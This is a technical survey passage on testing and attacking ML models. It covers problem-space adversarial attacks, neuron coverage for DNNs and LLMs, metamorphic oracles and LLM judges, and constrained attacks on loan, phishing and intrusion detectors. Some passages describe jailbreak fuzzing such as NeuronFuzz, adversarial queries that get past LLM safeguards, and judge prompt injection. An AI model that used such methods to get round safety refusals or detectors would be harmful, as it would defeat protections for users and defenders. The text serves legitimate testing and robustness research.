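Pierazzi and colleagues do not list syntactic validity as a separate constraint. In their survey of earlier attacks, they classify limits on pixel values under available transformations, and the requirement that a PDF still open under plausibility. Of their constraints, preserved semantics corresponds least closely to fuzzing. A fuzzer can usually change what a seed means, because a crash is a failure regardless of the input's meaning, whereas an attack on a classifier has to preserve the input's true label.

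### Side effects and the two theorems

Suppose an applicant wants to borrow 12,000, interest-free, and the bank would be right to decline. The model considers only the monthly payment and the term in months, and the attack objective for approval is

f(x) = payment / 100 + term / 10 − 6.9.

A loan of 12,000 repaid over 24 months has a monthly payment of 500, so f is 0.5 and the model declines it. In feature space, cutting the payment to 400 and leaving the term at 24 months lowers f to −0.5, so the model would approve it. But a real loan of 12,000 with payments of 400 takes 30 months to repay, and the six extra months raise f to 0.1, so the model still declines it.

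Pierazzi and colleagues call such unplanned changes side-effect features, written η:

φ(T(z)) = x + δ* + η,

where δ* is the best change in feature space. Here δ* takes 100 off the payment and η adds six months to the term. They compare this to projection, which replaces a point that breaks the constraints with the nearest point that satisfies them. Side effects follow no particular direction, so they can help an attack as well as hurt it.

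Their first theorem is that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack does, because the difference between a successful real object's features and the original ones is a successful δ. The loan shows that the reverse doesn't hold. The lowest f for any whole number of months is about 0.03, at 35 months, so no real application for 12,000 succeeds.

Under the second theorem, the existence of a feature-space attack implies that a problem-space attack exists if the attacker can produce every permitted δ exactly through some valid change to the real object. Images come close to meeting this condition because an attacker can set each pixel independently. The condition is stronger than necessary, since a single achievable δ that works would be enough. If the condition holds only for some features, the attacker can restrict the search to those.

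The bank could have added the rule payment × term = 12,000 to Ω, and the feature-space search would have correctly found nothing. For software, such as the Android apps that Pierazzi and colleagues studied, nobody can write all the relationships as a formula. Adding one function call may require new parameters, imports and names. An attacker can use the model's gradient to find promising changes, or mutate real objects and learn from the results, much as a fuzzer does.

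### How often generated images stay valid

People often have to judge whether an input has kept its label, and studies of image classifiers have measured how often test generators produce inputs that do. Riccio and Tonella ran five generators on handwritten digits and photographs of house numbers, and four of the five on general photographs as well. Every generated image made the classifier change its answer. They then recruited 220 people and had two people label each image or mark it as outside the domain. They dropped images on which the two disagreed about validity.

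The averages across generators were:

| Images | Valid, according to people | Valid images that kept their label | Accuracy of two automatic validators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 96% | 79% | 67% and 83% |
| House numbers | 81% | 38% | 70% and 76% |
| General photographs | 88% | 93% | 87% and 87% |

Validity alone isn't enough, because a valid image may no longer match its original label. People recognised 90% of one generator's images as house numbers, but only 9% of those had kept their label. One image began as a 5, but the assessors saw a 1, so the classifier was right to stop calling it a 5. Multiplying the two rates for each generator suggests that only about a third of the apparent failures on house numbers were real.

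The two automatic validators agreed with people 78% of the time overall. Each uses a network trained to compress and rebuild the classifier's training images, and rejects images that the network rebuilds badly. This measures resemblance to the training data, which isn't quite the same as validity. The validators rejected about two-thirds of one generator's digits even though people accepted them, largely because the backgrounds weren't completely black. They also passed some photographs that people saw as meaningless patchworks. Neither validator checks whether the label has changed.

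These results come from narrow tests. Every digit started as a 5 and every general photograph as a pizza, with only 20 photographs per generator.

*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) compared three kinds of image-generating model using the same search method and 364 assessors. Diffusion models, which create images by gradually removing noise, did well on photographs. With the larger of two mutation sizes, people judged all 73 of their misclassified pizza images valid, and 86% of those kept their label. For teddy bears, 94% were valid, but only 56% of those kept their label. House numbers were again difficult, and no generator produced more than 15 valid, label-preserving images from 100 seeds.

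Larger mutations didn't consistently make the images less valid, possibly because the search kept the numbers it mutated within the range seen in training. This limit works somewhat like a software precondition, but Maryam and colleagues note that it is harder to interpret. A limit on one of an image generator's internal numbers has no obvious meaning to a tester, unlike a rule that an age can't be negative.

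*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) describes a newer generator that fooled the photograph classifiers every time. Assessors judged that 79% of its images kept their label, compared with 46% and 29% for two earlier generators. The study had only 20 usable responses, agreement between assessors was no better than fair, and the 46% figure is based on four images.

Better validators may reduce the need for people. In *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) combine several measures of the difference between two images with active learning, in which the tool selects the examples to label. This improved average accuracy by at least 12.9% over the methods they compared it with, though people still have to label some examples.

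## Finding failures without code coverage or crashes

Code coverage and crashes, the usual signals in fuzzing, are of little use when the target is a neural network. A network does nearly the same multiplications and additions for every input, so a single input can run almost all of the code. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) tested this on 15 networks that recognised images, steered cars or detected malware, and found that ten randomly chosen inputs ran 100% of the code of every network.

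Reaching new code is an imperfect guide to finding bugs even in ordinary software, as Fratric's libxslt bug showed, but it at least reflects decisions that a programmer wrote as branches. A neural network's decisions depend on numbers learned in training, so a tester who wants feedback from inside the network has to measure something other than code coverage. The tester also needs an oracle that can recognise a wrong answer.

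### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues suggested counting neurons instead. A neuron is a small unit that combines numbers from the units before it and outputs a number of its own, called its activation. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test input pushes above a chosen threshold:

NC(T) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for some x in T}| / |N|,

where T is the set of test inputs, N the set of neurons, out(n, x) the activation of neuron n on input x, and t the threshold. (The formula printed in the paper has "for all x", which doesn't match its definition in words.)

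Suppose a loan model has four neurons and the threshold is 0.5:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Application B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Together the two applications cover three of the four neurons, or 75%. A fuzzer that already had A would keep B because B adds neuron 2 to the coverage. On Pei and colleagues' 15 networks, the ten inputs that ran all the code covered between 0.3% and 33.1% of the neurons, so a fuzzer could still search for inputs that cover more.

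Two variants use the range of activations that each neuron had on the training data. K-multisection coverage divides this range into k sections and counts how many of them the tests reach:

KMNC(T) = (sections reached) / (k × |N|).

Boundary coverage adds the number of neurons that some test pushes below their training minimum to the number that some test pushes above their training maximum, then divides the total by 2|N|.

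All these measures depend on the tester's choices. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) found that 5,000 ordinary texts covered practically every neuron in BERT, a small language model from 2018, at a threshold of 0.25, which left almost no coverage for a fuzzer to add. A language model also produces a separate set of activations for each token, so the tester has to decide which to count. Ren and colleagues averaged over all the tokens in the input.

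A newer measure, NLC, needs no threshold because it uses how much neuron activations vary and how they vary together. But variance can fall as a test set grows. If a neuron's activations on two tests are 10 and −10, their variance is 100. Adding two tests with activations of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the first two tests are still in the set. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* to argue that NLC isn't a proper coverage measure.

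NLC's developers proposed ignoring any test that lowers the value, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. If the tests with 5 and −5 come first, all four count and the result is 62.5. If the other two come first, the result is 100. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered the measure by up to 10.42%.

### Whether higher coverage finds more failures

Even if different kinds of input produce different activations, a search for higher neuron coverage may not find more failures. A loan model, for example, might use different neurons for farmers and for teachers and still make correct decisions about both.

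Good evidence supports the first claim. In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) started by giving four language models 1,500 ordinary queries each. Adding 500 paraphrases raised neuron coverage by an average of 3.16% in the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. Adding 500 adversarial queries, meant to get past the models' safeguards, raised it by 15.23%.

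Other measures were worse at identifying paraphrases as redundant. The measure in *TensorFuzz* (2018), an early coverage-guided fuzzer for neural networks, counts clusters of similar activations. It rose by 24.09% when Zhou and colleagues added the paraphrases.

Zhou and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell ordinary queries from adversarial ones, using only the number of active neurons in each attention layer. For the smallest model, that meant just 12 numbers. Accuracy averaged 93.61% across three models, which is impressive for so little information, but the classifier may partly have learned to recognise a style of writing. Zhou and colleagues note that adversarial queries often use unusual templates, and these queries raised coverage even in models without safety training. The classifier also doesn't determine whether the model's answer was wrong.

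The second claim looked doubtful from the start. DeepXplore, Pei and colleagues' tool, searches for inputs on which similar networks disagree, and a tester can add neuron coverage as an extra goal. In three experiments on handwritten digits, adding this goal reduced the number of disagreements found each time, for example from 871 to 776. Pei and colleagues argue that the disagreements found with the extra goal were more diverse, and that many near-copies of one failure are worth little. This defence is reasonable, but they measured diversity by how much the pixels differed from the original image, which doesn't show how many different causes the failures had.

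*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that early successes with coverage probably came from searching for adversarial inputs, not from the high coverage itself. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues tested the claim on a larger scale in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). They modified two standard attack algorithms to activate more neurons and generated 2,095 test sets for eight image and driving models. Only two of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and the number of failures found, while 33 showed a negative one. Images also tended to be less natural when coverage was higher. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that coverage-driven methods found fewer failures in image models than gradient-based methods did.

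Ren and colleagues examined whether language models are any different by testing seven coverage criteria on five models and four main tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. In one experiment, they made small changes, such as misspelling a word, to texts that a model had classified correctly. The altered texts raised coverage whether or not they made the model change its answer, but those that caused errors raised it by only 0.32% more than the harmless ones. Nearly all of the increase came from adding new texts.

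Coverage was better at measuring variety. On the classification tasks, it ranked test sets in the expected order in 26 of 33 cases when they differed in how widely their texts were spread, and in 30 of 33 when they differed in the balance between categories. But Kim and colleagues, criticising an earlier study with a similar design, warn against equating coverage with diversity. A varied test set also won't necessarily find many failures.

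Ren and colleagues then built coverage-guided fuzzers. Each started from 1,000 texts and generated 10,000 more by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words:

| Feedback | Texts that changed the model's answer |
|---|---|
| None (random mutation) | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Boundary coverage, upper limit only | 1,801 |
| All three combined | 2,045 |

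The 15 extra failures that neuron coverage found could easily be due to chance. If the tests were independent, the count would typically vary by about 37 between runs. The combined version found 29% more failures than random mutation, which is a real gain. However, the combined version took about 265 seconds, and Ren and colleagues give no time for random mutation, which might have found as many failures if it had run for as long. The largest model had 7 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards, and coverage takes longer to calculate on larger models.

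Boundary coverage may have done better than plain neuron coverage because it counts activations that the model never produced in training, where the model's answers may be less reliable. In a small trial by Zhou and colleagues on one model, choosing adversarial queries by coverage gave more successes than choosing them at random, which also gives some support to the second claim.

### Feedback aimed at one kind of failure

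Neuron coverage rewards any new activation, whether or not it is related to a failure. A tester looking for one kind of failure can use more specific feedback. *NeuronFuzz* (Xu, Roslan and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuzzer that tests whether language models refuse harmful requests. Before the model writes any response, the fuzzer calculates a score from a small set of neurons whose activations differ between harmful and harmless requests. It uses this score to decide which inputs to keep.

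Most earlier fuzzers for this purpose judge a model's response only once it is complete. This is slow, and it gives little guidance when the model refuses almost every time, because an input that nearly succeeded gets the same result as one that had no chance. FANDANGO's fitness score solves a similar problem for validity.

Xu and colleagues report that NeuronFuzz succeeded up to 48 percentage points more often than the methods they compared it with. The result suggests that activations can be useful feedback, but it is weak evidence about the value of coverage, since NeuronFuzz isn't designed to activate as many neurons as possible. The method also requires access to the model's internals and examples of requests that the model should refuse.

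### Deciding whether an answer is wrong

Feedback can help a tester choose which inputs to try next, but the tester still needs an oracle to tell whether an output is wrong. The simplest oracle is a known answer. For example, a tester can generate sums from the calculator's grammar, work out the answers with ordinary software, and check whether a language model gets them right.

For most tasks, people have to supply the correct labels, which is expensive and can be difficult. Pei and colleagues point out that even a security professional may struggle to tell whether a file is malicious without running it. If the label is wrong, a model's correct answer looks like a failure. The same happens if the fuzzer changes an input so much that its original label no longer applies, as with many of the generated house numbers.

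DeepXplore avoids the need for labels by comparing several networks that do the same job. If their outputs differ, at least one network is probably wrong. But the comparison can't reveal a mistake that all the networks share, and similar networks are likely to share many. When the training data of two networks differed by a single example, DeepXplore found no difference in their outputs within 1,000 steps.

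Metamorphic testing needs only one model and no labels, because it checks how answers relate to each other. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning et al., 2025) gives the example of a program that calculates sines. Few people know the sine of 0.7, but sin(π − x) equals sin(x) for every x. If the program gives clearly different values for 0.7 and π − 0.7, at least one of them is wrong.

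With AI models, the usual relation is that a meaning-preserving change T should leave the answer of the model f unchanged:

f(T(x)) = f(x).

For example, a slightly darker picture of a road should lead to the same steering decision, but one of the driving networks that Pei and colleagues tested turned left for the original picture and right, into a guardrail, for the darker one. Asgari and colleagues reviewed 45 papers that apply such tests to models of code. A tester might rewrite a `for` loop as an equivalent `while` loop and check whether a bug-finding model gives the same result.

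The test raises a false alarm if the change to the input also changes the right answer. Ren and colleagues decided against swapping words because a swap can turn "I saw a man with a telescope" into "I saw a telescope with a man". They allowed changes of tense, but these can affect whether one sentence follows from another, which is what one of their tasks asks the system to decide. Some of the failures they counted may therefore have been correct answers to the changed inputs.

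Which changes are safe depends on the task. Replacing 3 with 4 in a program usually changes its output, but a variable that holds the number is still an integer. The change is therefore safe for testing a model that predicts variable types, but not for testing one that predicts a program's output.

Metamorphic tests also miss consistent errors. A sine program that always returns 0 satisfies the relation above, and a loan model that declines everyone gives the same answer before and after any change. Testing a few examples with known answers would catch both errors.

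For open-ended tasks, such as summarising a report, there may be no single right answer, and it can be hard to define a useful relation between answers. Testers can instead give another language model the answer and a description of what counts as a failure, then ask for a verdict. This model judge can assess almost any text, but it can miss real failures and flag good answers. It is also vulnerable to prompt injection in the text it reads.

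A fuzzer can make a judge's mistakes more damaging. If it keeps every input the judge flags, it will collect false positives along with real failures, and then generate more of both.

### Random outputs

Language models usually choose their tokens at random, so the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, and a paraphrase of the question makes no difference to this rate. If the tester asks each version once, the answers will disagree with probability

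2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%.

A metamorphic test would count each of these disagreements as a failure caused by the paraphrase. Asking each version five times and comparing the majority answers lowers the disagreement rate to about 1.7%, but takes five times as many queries.

Random outputs can also hide failures. If a model answers an input wrongly on one run in 20, a single test misses the problem 95% of the time. Randomness makes shrinking a failing input unreliable too. If the fuzzer removes an irrelevant part and the model happens to answer correctly on the next run, the fuzzer may treat that part as necessary to the failure.

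The tester can reduce the randomness by making the model always choose its most probable token. But users who get randomly sampled answers may see failures that never appear in such a test.

### How many reports are real

When failures are rare, even a fairly accurate judge can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a fuzzer runs 10,000 tests, of which 0.5% expose real failures. A judge catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest:

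| | Tests | Flagged by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 50 | 45 |
| No failure | 9,950 | 199 |
| Total | 10,000 | 244 |

Only 45 of the 244 reports, or about 18%, are real. In general, the share of reports that are real is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f),

where p is the share of tests that expose a failure, s is the share of failures that the judge catches, and f is the share of other tests that it wrongly flags. If 16% of tests exposed failures, roughly the rate that Ren and colleagues got from random mutation, about 90% of the same judge's reports would be real. A judge that works well on a weak model can therefore become much less useful as the model improves.

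In this example, reducing false alarms helps much more than catching the last few failures. A judge that caught all 50 failures but still wrongly flagged 2% of the other tests would be right in only 20% of its reports. If it still caught 45 but wrongly flagged only 0.2%, it would be right in 69%.

The tester can also check the flagged answers by hand, since reading 244 is far less work than reading 10,000. Running the same judge again takes less effort, but it helps only with random mistakes, because a judge that consistently misreads a certain phrase will probably misread it again.

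False alarms also make it harder to tell whether one fuzzer is better than another. Suppose better feedback raises the number of real failures from 50 to 60 in 10,000 tests. The judge would then catch 54 of them and wrongly flag 199 other tests, so total reports would rise from 244 to 253. Chance alone could easily change the total by more than nine, so the tester couldn't detect the 20% improvement without checking the reports.

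## Adversarial records, network traffic and programs that stay valid

A fuzzer's methods are easiest to try on models that use tabular data, because a tester can write down many of the rules for valid data. Each row is a record, such as one loan application, and each column is a feature, such as the amount borrowed. Some rules limit a single feature, and others relate several features.

Suppose an applicant borrows 10,000 over 36 months at 1% interest a month. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, give the formula that links the monthly instalment I to the amount L, the monthly rate R and the term T:

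I = L × R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1).

Since 1.01^36 is about 1.4308, the instalment is 332.14. If an attack lowers the amount to 9,800 without changing the instalment, the record becomes impossible, because a loan of 9,800 on those terms costs 325.50 a month. The attack repairs the record by setting the instalment to 325.50. A real bank would probably calculate this figure itself, so the repair also imitates what would happen to the application after the applicant sent it.

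The new instalment is a side effect, like the extra months in the earlier interest-free loan example, and it can undo the approval. An attack therefore has to satisfy the rules and fool the model at the same time.

### Gradient steps with repair

An attacker who has the full model can calculate its gradient, which shows how a small change in each feature affects the model's error. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack on image classifiers, takes repeated steps that increase the error. After each step, PGD moves the input back to within a fixed distance of the original if it has gone too far, but it doesn't take instalments into account.

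Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, adapt PGD to tables in an attack called CAPGD. It first turns each rule into a penalty that is zero when the record satisfies the rule and grows with the size of the violation:

| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| a equals b | The difference between a and b |
| a is at most b | a − b if that is positive, otherwise 0 |
| Both of two rules hold | The sum of their penalties |
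| At least one of two rules holds | The smaller penalty |

For the record with an amount of 9,800 and an instalment of 332.14, the penalty is 6.64. CAPGD then searches for a record x that maximises

error(x) − (sum of the penalties of x).

Each round of the search has four steps:

1. Calculate the gradient of this quantity and move the record along it, keeping some of the direction of the previous move.
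2. If the record is now too far from the original, pull it back.
3. Recalculate every feature that a formula determines, such as the instalment.
4. At certain rounds, check the progress. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent moves helped, or the best result has stopped improving, halve the step size.

CAPGD runs this search twice, once from the original record and once from a random point near it. The second start reduces the risk of getting stuck among impossible records.

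Because the repair happens inside the loop, the next gradient is computed with the new instalment. Simonetto and colleagues had tried applying the rules only at the end, by running PGD and then using a solver to find a valid record near the result. They tested this on two neural networks, one trained on loans and the other trained to spot botnet traffic, which comes from hijacked computers. On the botnet data, the solver made every record valid, but none of them fooled the model any longer. On the loans, it found a valid record nearby in only 2.43% of cases, and none of those fooled the model either.

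### Evolving records with separate scores

The 2021 paper's other attack, MoEvA2, uses the model's scores but not its gradient. It is an evolutionary search much like the one in FANDANGO-RS. It rates each candidate record separately on how strongly the model still favours the original answer, how far the record is from the original, and how badly it breaks the rules.

1. MoEvA2 fills the population with copies of the original record. Random records worked less well in early trials, probably because the original already satisfies the rules.
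2. It creates new records by combining features from two parents and altering some of them at random. It leaves alone any feature that the attacker can't change, and keeps the others within their limits.
3. It selects the next generation by dominance, as FANDANGO-RS does, and returns to step 2.

A record that would be approved but has the wrong instalment can therefore survive alongside a valid record that is narrowly declined, and a later generation may combine the two into a record that is both valid and approved.

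MoEvA2 is slow, so Simonetto and colleagues built a combined attack, CAA, which tries CAPGD on every record and runs MoEvA2 only where CAPGD fails. The two methods often succeed on different records. Across the experiments, only CAPGD succeeded on 477 records, and only MoEvA2 succeeded on 953.

They tested all three attacks on data from Lending Club, a US lending company, which records whether each borrower repaid. They started from loans that weren't repaid and that the model had classified correctly. The table shows the percentage of unrepaid loans that each of five neural networks still got right after the attack, counting an invalid record as a failed attack:

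| Model | Before | CAPGD | MoEvA2 | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 27.1 | 10.7 | 7.9 |
| RLN | 68.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 2.6 | 24.1 | 2.4 |
| STG | 66.4 | 55.5 | 55.4 | 53.6 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 6.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

CAPGD took 1 to 5 seconds, MoEvA2 took 49 to 124, and CAA took 10 to 83. The five models were about equally accurate before the attack, so that accuracy could not be used to predict how differently they would behave under it.

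CAPGD failed completely on the botnet data, which has 360 rules linking its features. An earlier version, C-PGD, had also failed there. The explanation offered in 2021 was that each rule adds a penalty with its own gradient, and these gradients can point in opposite directions. MoEvA2 reduced one botnet model's accuracy from 96.1% to zero and another's from 95.1% to 40.8%, but barely affected the other three. One of those three, RLN, was robust only because the search was short. Its accuracy fell from 94% to below 40% when MoEvA2 ran for 200 generations instead of 100, and to zero after 1,000. The other two remained robust even in the longest search.

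### Mining the rules from old records

CAPGD and MoEvA2 need someone to write the rules. Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, describe a system that learns them from existing records. It looks for denial constraints, which forbid certain combinations of values in any pair of records. One for the loan data might be:

*No two loans have the same rate and term if the smaller loan's instalment is at least as high as the larger one's.*

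Suppose the existing records include a loan of 10,000 with an instalment of 332.14 and one of 9,700 with an instalment of 322.18, both on the terms above. A loan of 9,800 with an instalment of 332.14 breaks the constraint when CaFA compares it with the first record. An instalment of 330 for the same loan would break no constraint, although the correct figure is 325.50, because the mined constraint includes only the direction of the relationship between loan and instalment, not the formula.

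CaFA works in three stages:

1. It mines constraints that nearly all the records satisfy, tolerating a violation rate of up to 1% so that a few faulty records don't hide a useful rule. It then ranks the constraints and keeps the best.
2. It runs TabPGD, a version of PGD that scales each step to the range of the feature, rounds whole numbers and always chooses exactly one category. An optional extra repeats the attack several times, each time freezing the feature that contributed least, so that the final record differs from the original in few places.
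3. If the result breaks a mined constraint, CaFA frees a few features and asks the solver Z3 for values that satisfy all the constraints. It tries to free as few as possible, because each new value could undo the attack.

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested the mined constraints on customer records from a bank's marketing campaigns. The chosen set of 5,000 constraints accepted 88.3% of genuine records that CaFA hadn't seen. It rejected 75.1% of records that the researchers had deliberately broken using four rules known to hold. A much larger set rejected every broken record but accepted only 14.4% of the genuine ones.

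CaFA found valid, misclassified records more often than the other attacks tested, including C-PGD and MoEvA2. "Valid" here means only that the record satisfied the mined constraints. To test whether real web pages could match these records, the researchers tried to edit 11 real phishing pages, each to match the record CaFA had produced. About 55% of the edited pages worked as web pages and fooled the model. A version of CaFA without the mined constraints, which changed as few features as possible, did no worse. The mined constraints had missed some subtle relationships, such as those between the proportions of different kinds of link on a page.

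This weakens the case for mining, though 11 pages are very few. Changing a real record in only two or three places leaves few chances to break a rule, so limiting the number of changes may be a reasonable substitute for knowing the rules.

### How these attacks compare with fuzzing

Each attack resembles a method that fuzzers use to satisfy semantic rules:

| Attack | Similar method in fuzzing | Main difference |
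|---|---|---|
| CAPGD | Scoring how close an input is to being valid, and calculating checksums last | The gradient shows which way to move, while a fuzzer has to try changes and see |
| MoEvA2 | FANDANGO-RS's search with separate scores | The record must stay close to an original |
| CaFA | ISLearn's rules from samples, and ISLa's use of Z3 | The solver's answer must still fool the model |

CAA first runs a method that needs little compute, then uses a more compute-intensive one for what remains. The same order would make sense for a fuzzer. Unlike most fuzzers, though, these attacks must also leave the correct answer unchanged.

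The attacks address that last requirement only by limiting the distance between the original and altered records. Simonetto and colleagues allow a total distance of 0.5, so if every feature runs from 0 to 1, a single feature can move by half its range. With loans between 1,000 and 40,000, the attack could change the amount by up to 19,500, and a borrower who would default on 30,000 might well repay 10,500. CaFA's usual limit, a thirtieth of the range, would allow a change of 1,300. The Lending Club data can't be used to check whether the borrower would repay the altered loan, because it records only what happened to the original. Some of the decisions counted as errors in the table above may therefore have been sensible.

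### What happens when a test ignores the rules

In the 2021 experiments, Simonetto and colleagues reported how often each attack fooled a neural network with any record at all, and how often it did so with a valid one:

| Data | Attack | Any record | Valid record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | PGD | 22.2% | 0% |
| Loans | C-PGD | 22.0% | 9.9% |
| Loans | MoEvA2 | 99.9% | 97.5% |
| Botnet traffic | PGD | 100% | 0% |
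| Botnet traffic | C-PGD | 17.6% | 0% |
| Botnet traffic | MoEvA2 | 100% | 100% |

PGD's result on the botnet data can mislead a tester in two ways. A tester who counts every misclassified record will conclude that the model always fails, but those records describe traffic that can't exist. A tester who discards invalid records will see no successful attacks and may conclude that the model is safe, even though MoEvA2 found a valid attack for every record. Discarding invalid records tests the model only on the valid ones that a search that ignores validity happened to produce.

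The second mistake probably explains a finding by Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) in *Tabular Bench*. Their benchmark covers more than 200 models and five tasks, and it counts an invalid record as a failed attack. They found that ignoring the rules makes models seem more robust than they are and can lead a developer to choose the wrong model or defence. For models with standard training, resistance to attacks that ignored the rules was unrelated to resistance to attacks that followed them.

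Adversarial training, which adds adversarial records to the training data, often helped but was unreliable. On the loan data, it raised TabTransformer's accuracy under attack from 7.9% to 70.3%, but VIME's only from 2.4% to 10.4%. TabNet's training collapsed, and the resulting model misclassified every unrepaid loan even without an attack.

A defender can also add rules. The 2021 paper describes new features that record whether exactly one of two existing features is at or above its average. An attacker who moves one of the two across its average must also update the new feature, much as someone who edits a file must update its checksum. Adding these features reduced MoEvA2's success from 97.5% to 80.4% on the loans and from 100% to zero on the botnet data, even though the attack knew the added rules. An attack that recalculated the new features after every change, as CAPGD does with instalments,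 might get around much of this defence.

### Models pretrained on many tables

Since 2025, researchers have also tested tabular foundation models. These learn from large numbers of synthetic tables in advance. To make a prediction, they read a set of labelled records, called the context, together with the new record, and need no further training. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, ran CAA on two of them, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, and on several conventional models. The accuracies below, before and after the attack, are for the class an attacker would want to disguise:

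| Model | Loans | Phishing addresses | Intensive-care survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7% to 9.0% | 97.1% to 25.2% | 70.7% to 30.8% |
| TabICL | 59.6% to 10.2% | 96.7% to 20.2% | 75.5% to 30.5% |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 67.9% to 10.3% | 97.4% to 16.3% | 80.4% to 35.7% |
| STG (neural network) | 66.0% to 52.6% | 93.3% to 56.9% | 77.6% to 63.6% |

The foundation models were about as fragile as XGBoost, a widely used method, and much more fragile than STG. An attacker may not need access to them. Loan records made to fool another model, VIME, reduced TabPFNv2's accuracy to 9.9% and TabICL's to 8.8%, about as low as direct attacks did.

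Djilani and colleagues also tried a defence that does not change the model's weights. It gradually replaces records in the context with adversarial versions that keep their correct labels. On the loan data, this raised accuracy under attack from 9.9% to as much as 41.2%, still below the accuracy of the best conventional models with adversarial training.

### Network traffic as records

An intrusion detector usually examines flows, which are summaries of the packets that two machines exchanged, with features such as the protocol, the number of packets and the total bytes. The rules for a valid flow come partly from the protocols and partly from arithmetic. For example, if a calendar app and its server exchange four packets totalling 2,000 bytes, the mean packet size must be 500 bytes.

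Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, ran seven well-known attacks on a detector and checked the results against such rules. For instance, a TCP flow can't list a service that runs only over a different protocol. For the worst attack, 80.3% of the adversarial flows were invalid. Attacks that alter every feature, such as PGD, did badly, while one that changes only a few features was more practical. This agrees with CaFA's phishing test.

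When Grini and colleagues removed the invalid flows, a measure they call severity fell by between 52.49% and 99.84% for most of the attacks. This is good evidence that earlier tests exaggerated the danger from those attacks, but weaker evidence that the detectors are safe, because none of the seven attacks was designed to produce valid flows.

Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, used a tool called AURORA to score a detector's robustness from 0 to 100, giving less weight to attacks that produce unrealistic flows. One attack designed for images put values as high as 247,739 in columns that may contain only 0 or 1. It changed the detector's answer for 81.8% of flows, but AURORA's weighting reduced that rate to 0.12%. A version that kept the columns valid changed the answer for 42.9% of flows, and the weighting did not reduce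 that rate.

| Attacks | Average score | Score against the strongest attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Original versions | 83 | 73 |
| Versions that keep columns valid, plus A2PM | 65 | 13 |

A tester who used the original attacks would have called this detector very robust. However, most of the drop to 13 comes from A2PM, a fast method that appears only in the second row and changed 89.2% of answers. Without it, AURORA's formula would give a score of about 56. Choosing an attack suited to tables therefore mattered more here than correcting attacks designed for images. AURORA also checks each column only on its own, so a flow could pass with a mean packet size that contradicts its totals.

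A high success rate may also show only that a model is sensitive to any disturbance. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) compared an attack based on PGD with random noise of the same maximum size. On one network dataset, the attack fooled TabICL 35 percentage points more often than noise did when the changes were small, but the difference was less than one point when the changes were ten times larger. On another dataset, large changes fooled XGBoost 64.7% of the time, compared with 26.1% for noise, so the attack's choice of direction clearly mattered there. The researchers did not enforce traffic rules, and they present the results as weaknesses of the models, not as proof that anyone could send such traffic.

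### From flows to packets

A flow that passes every check may still not correspond to any actual set of packets. Suppose an attack wants to reduce the calendar app's mean packet size from 500 bytes to 450. If it can only add packets, it could add one of 250 bytes, bringing the flow to five packets and 2,250 bytes. That gives the right mean, but it also changes the packet count and the total bytes, and either change could alter the detector's output. The traffic is replayable only if a tester can also send it over a network and the receiving machine responds as before.

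One way to reduce such side effects is to change only features that depend little on the others. *NetDiffuser* (Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues, 2026) identifies these features automatically and uses a diffusion model to keep the changes realistic. Its success rate was up to 29.93% higher than those of the attacks it was compared with, and detectors of adversarial inputs had more trouble recognising its flows. But it still works on flows, so it produces a set of features rather than traffic.

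*PLAA* (You, 2026) instead builds the traffic packet by packet and checks at each stage that it still does what the original did. The method evaded detectors 92.78% of the time on average across three public datasets, so requiring valid packets doesn't make evasion rare, at least for a method designed around that requirement. MoEvA2 similarly found valid records where PGD had found none.

Working with real packets demands more of the attacker. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) reviews several attacks that alter traffic directly. One assumes that the attacker knows how the detector calculates its features. Others avoid querying the detector but need a substitute model or a model of normal traffic, trained on data similar to the victim's, which an outsider may not have. A success rate measured on a public dataset, where the attacker and the detector learn from similar traffic, could therefore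 overstate how well the attack would work on a real network, even if every packet is valid.

### Programs

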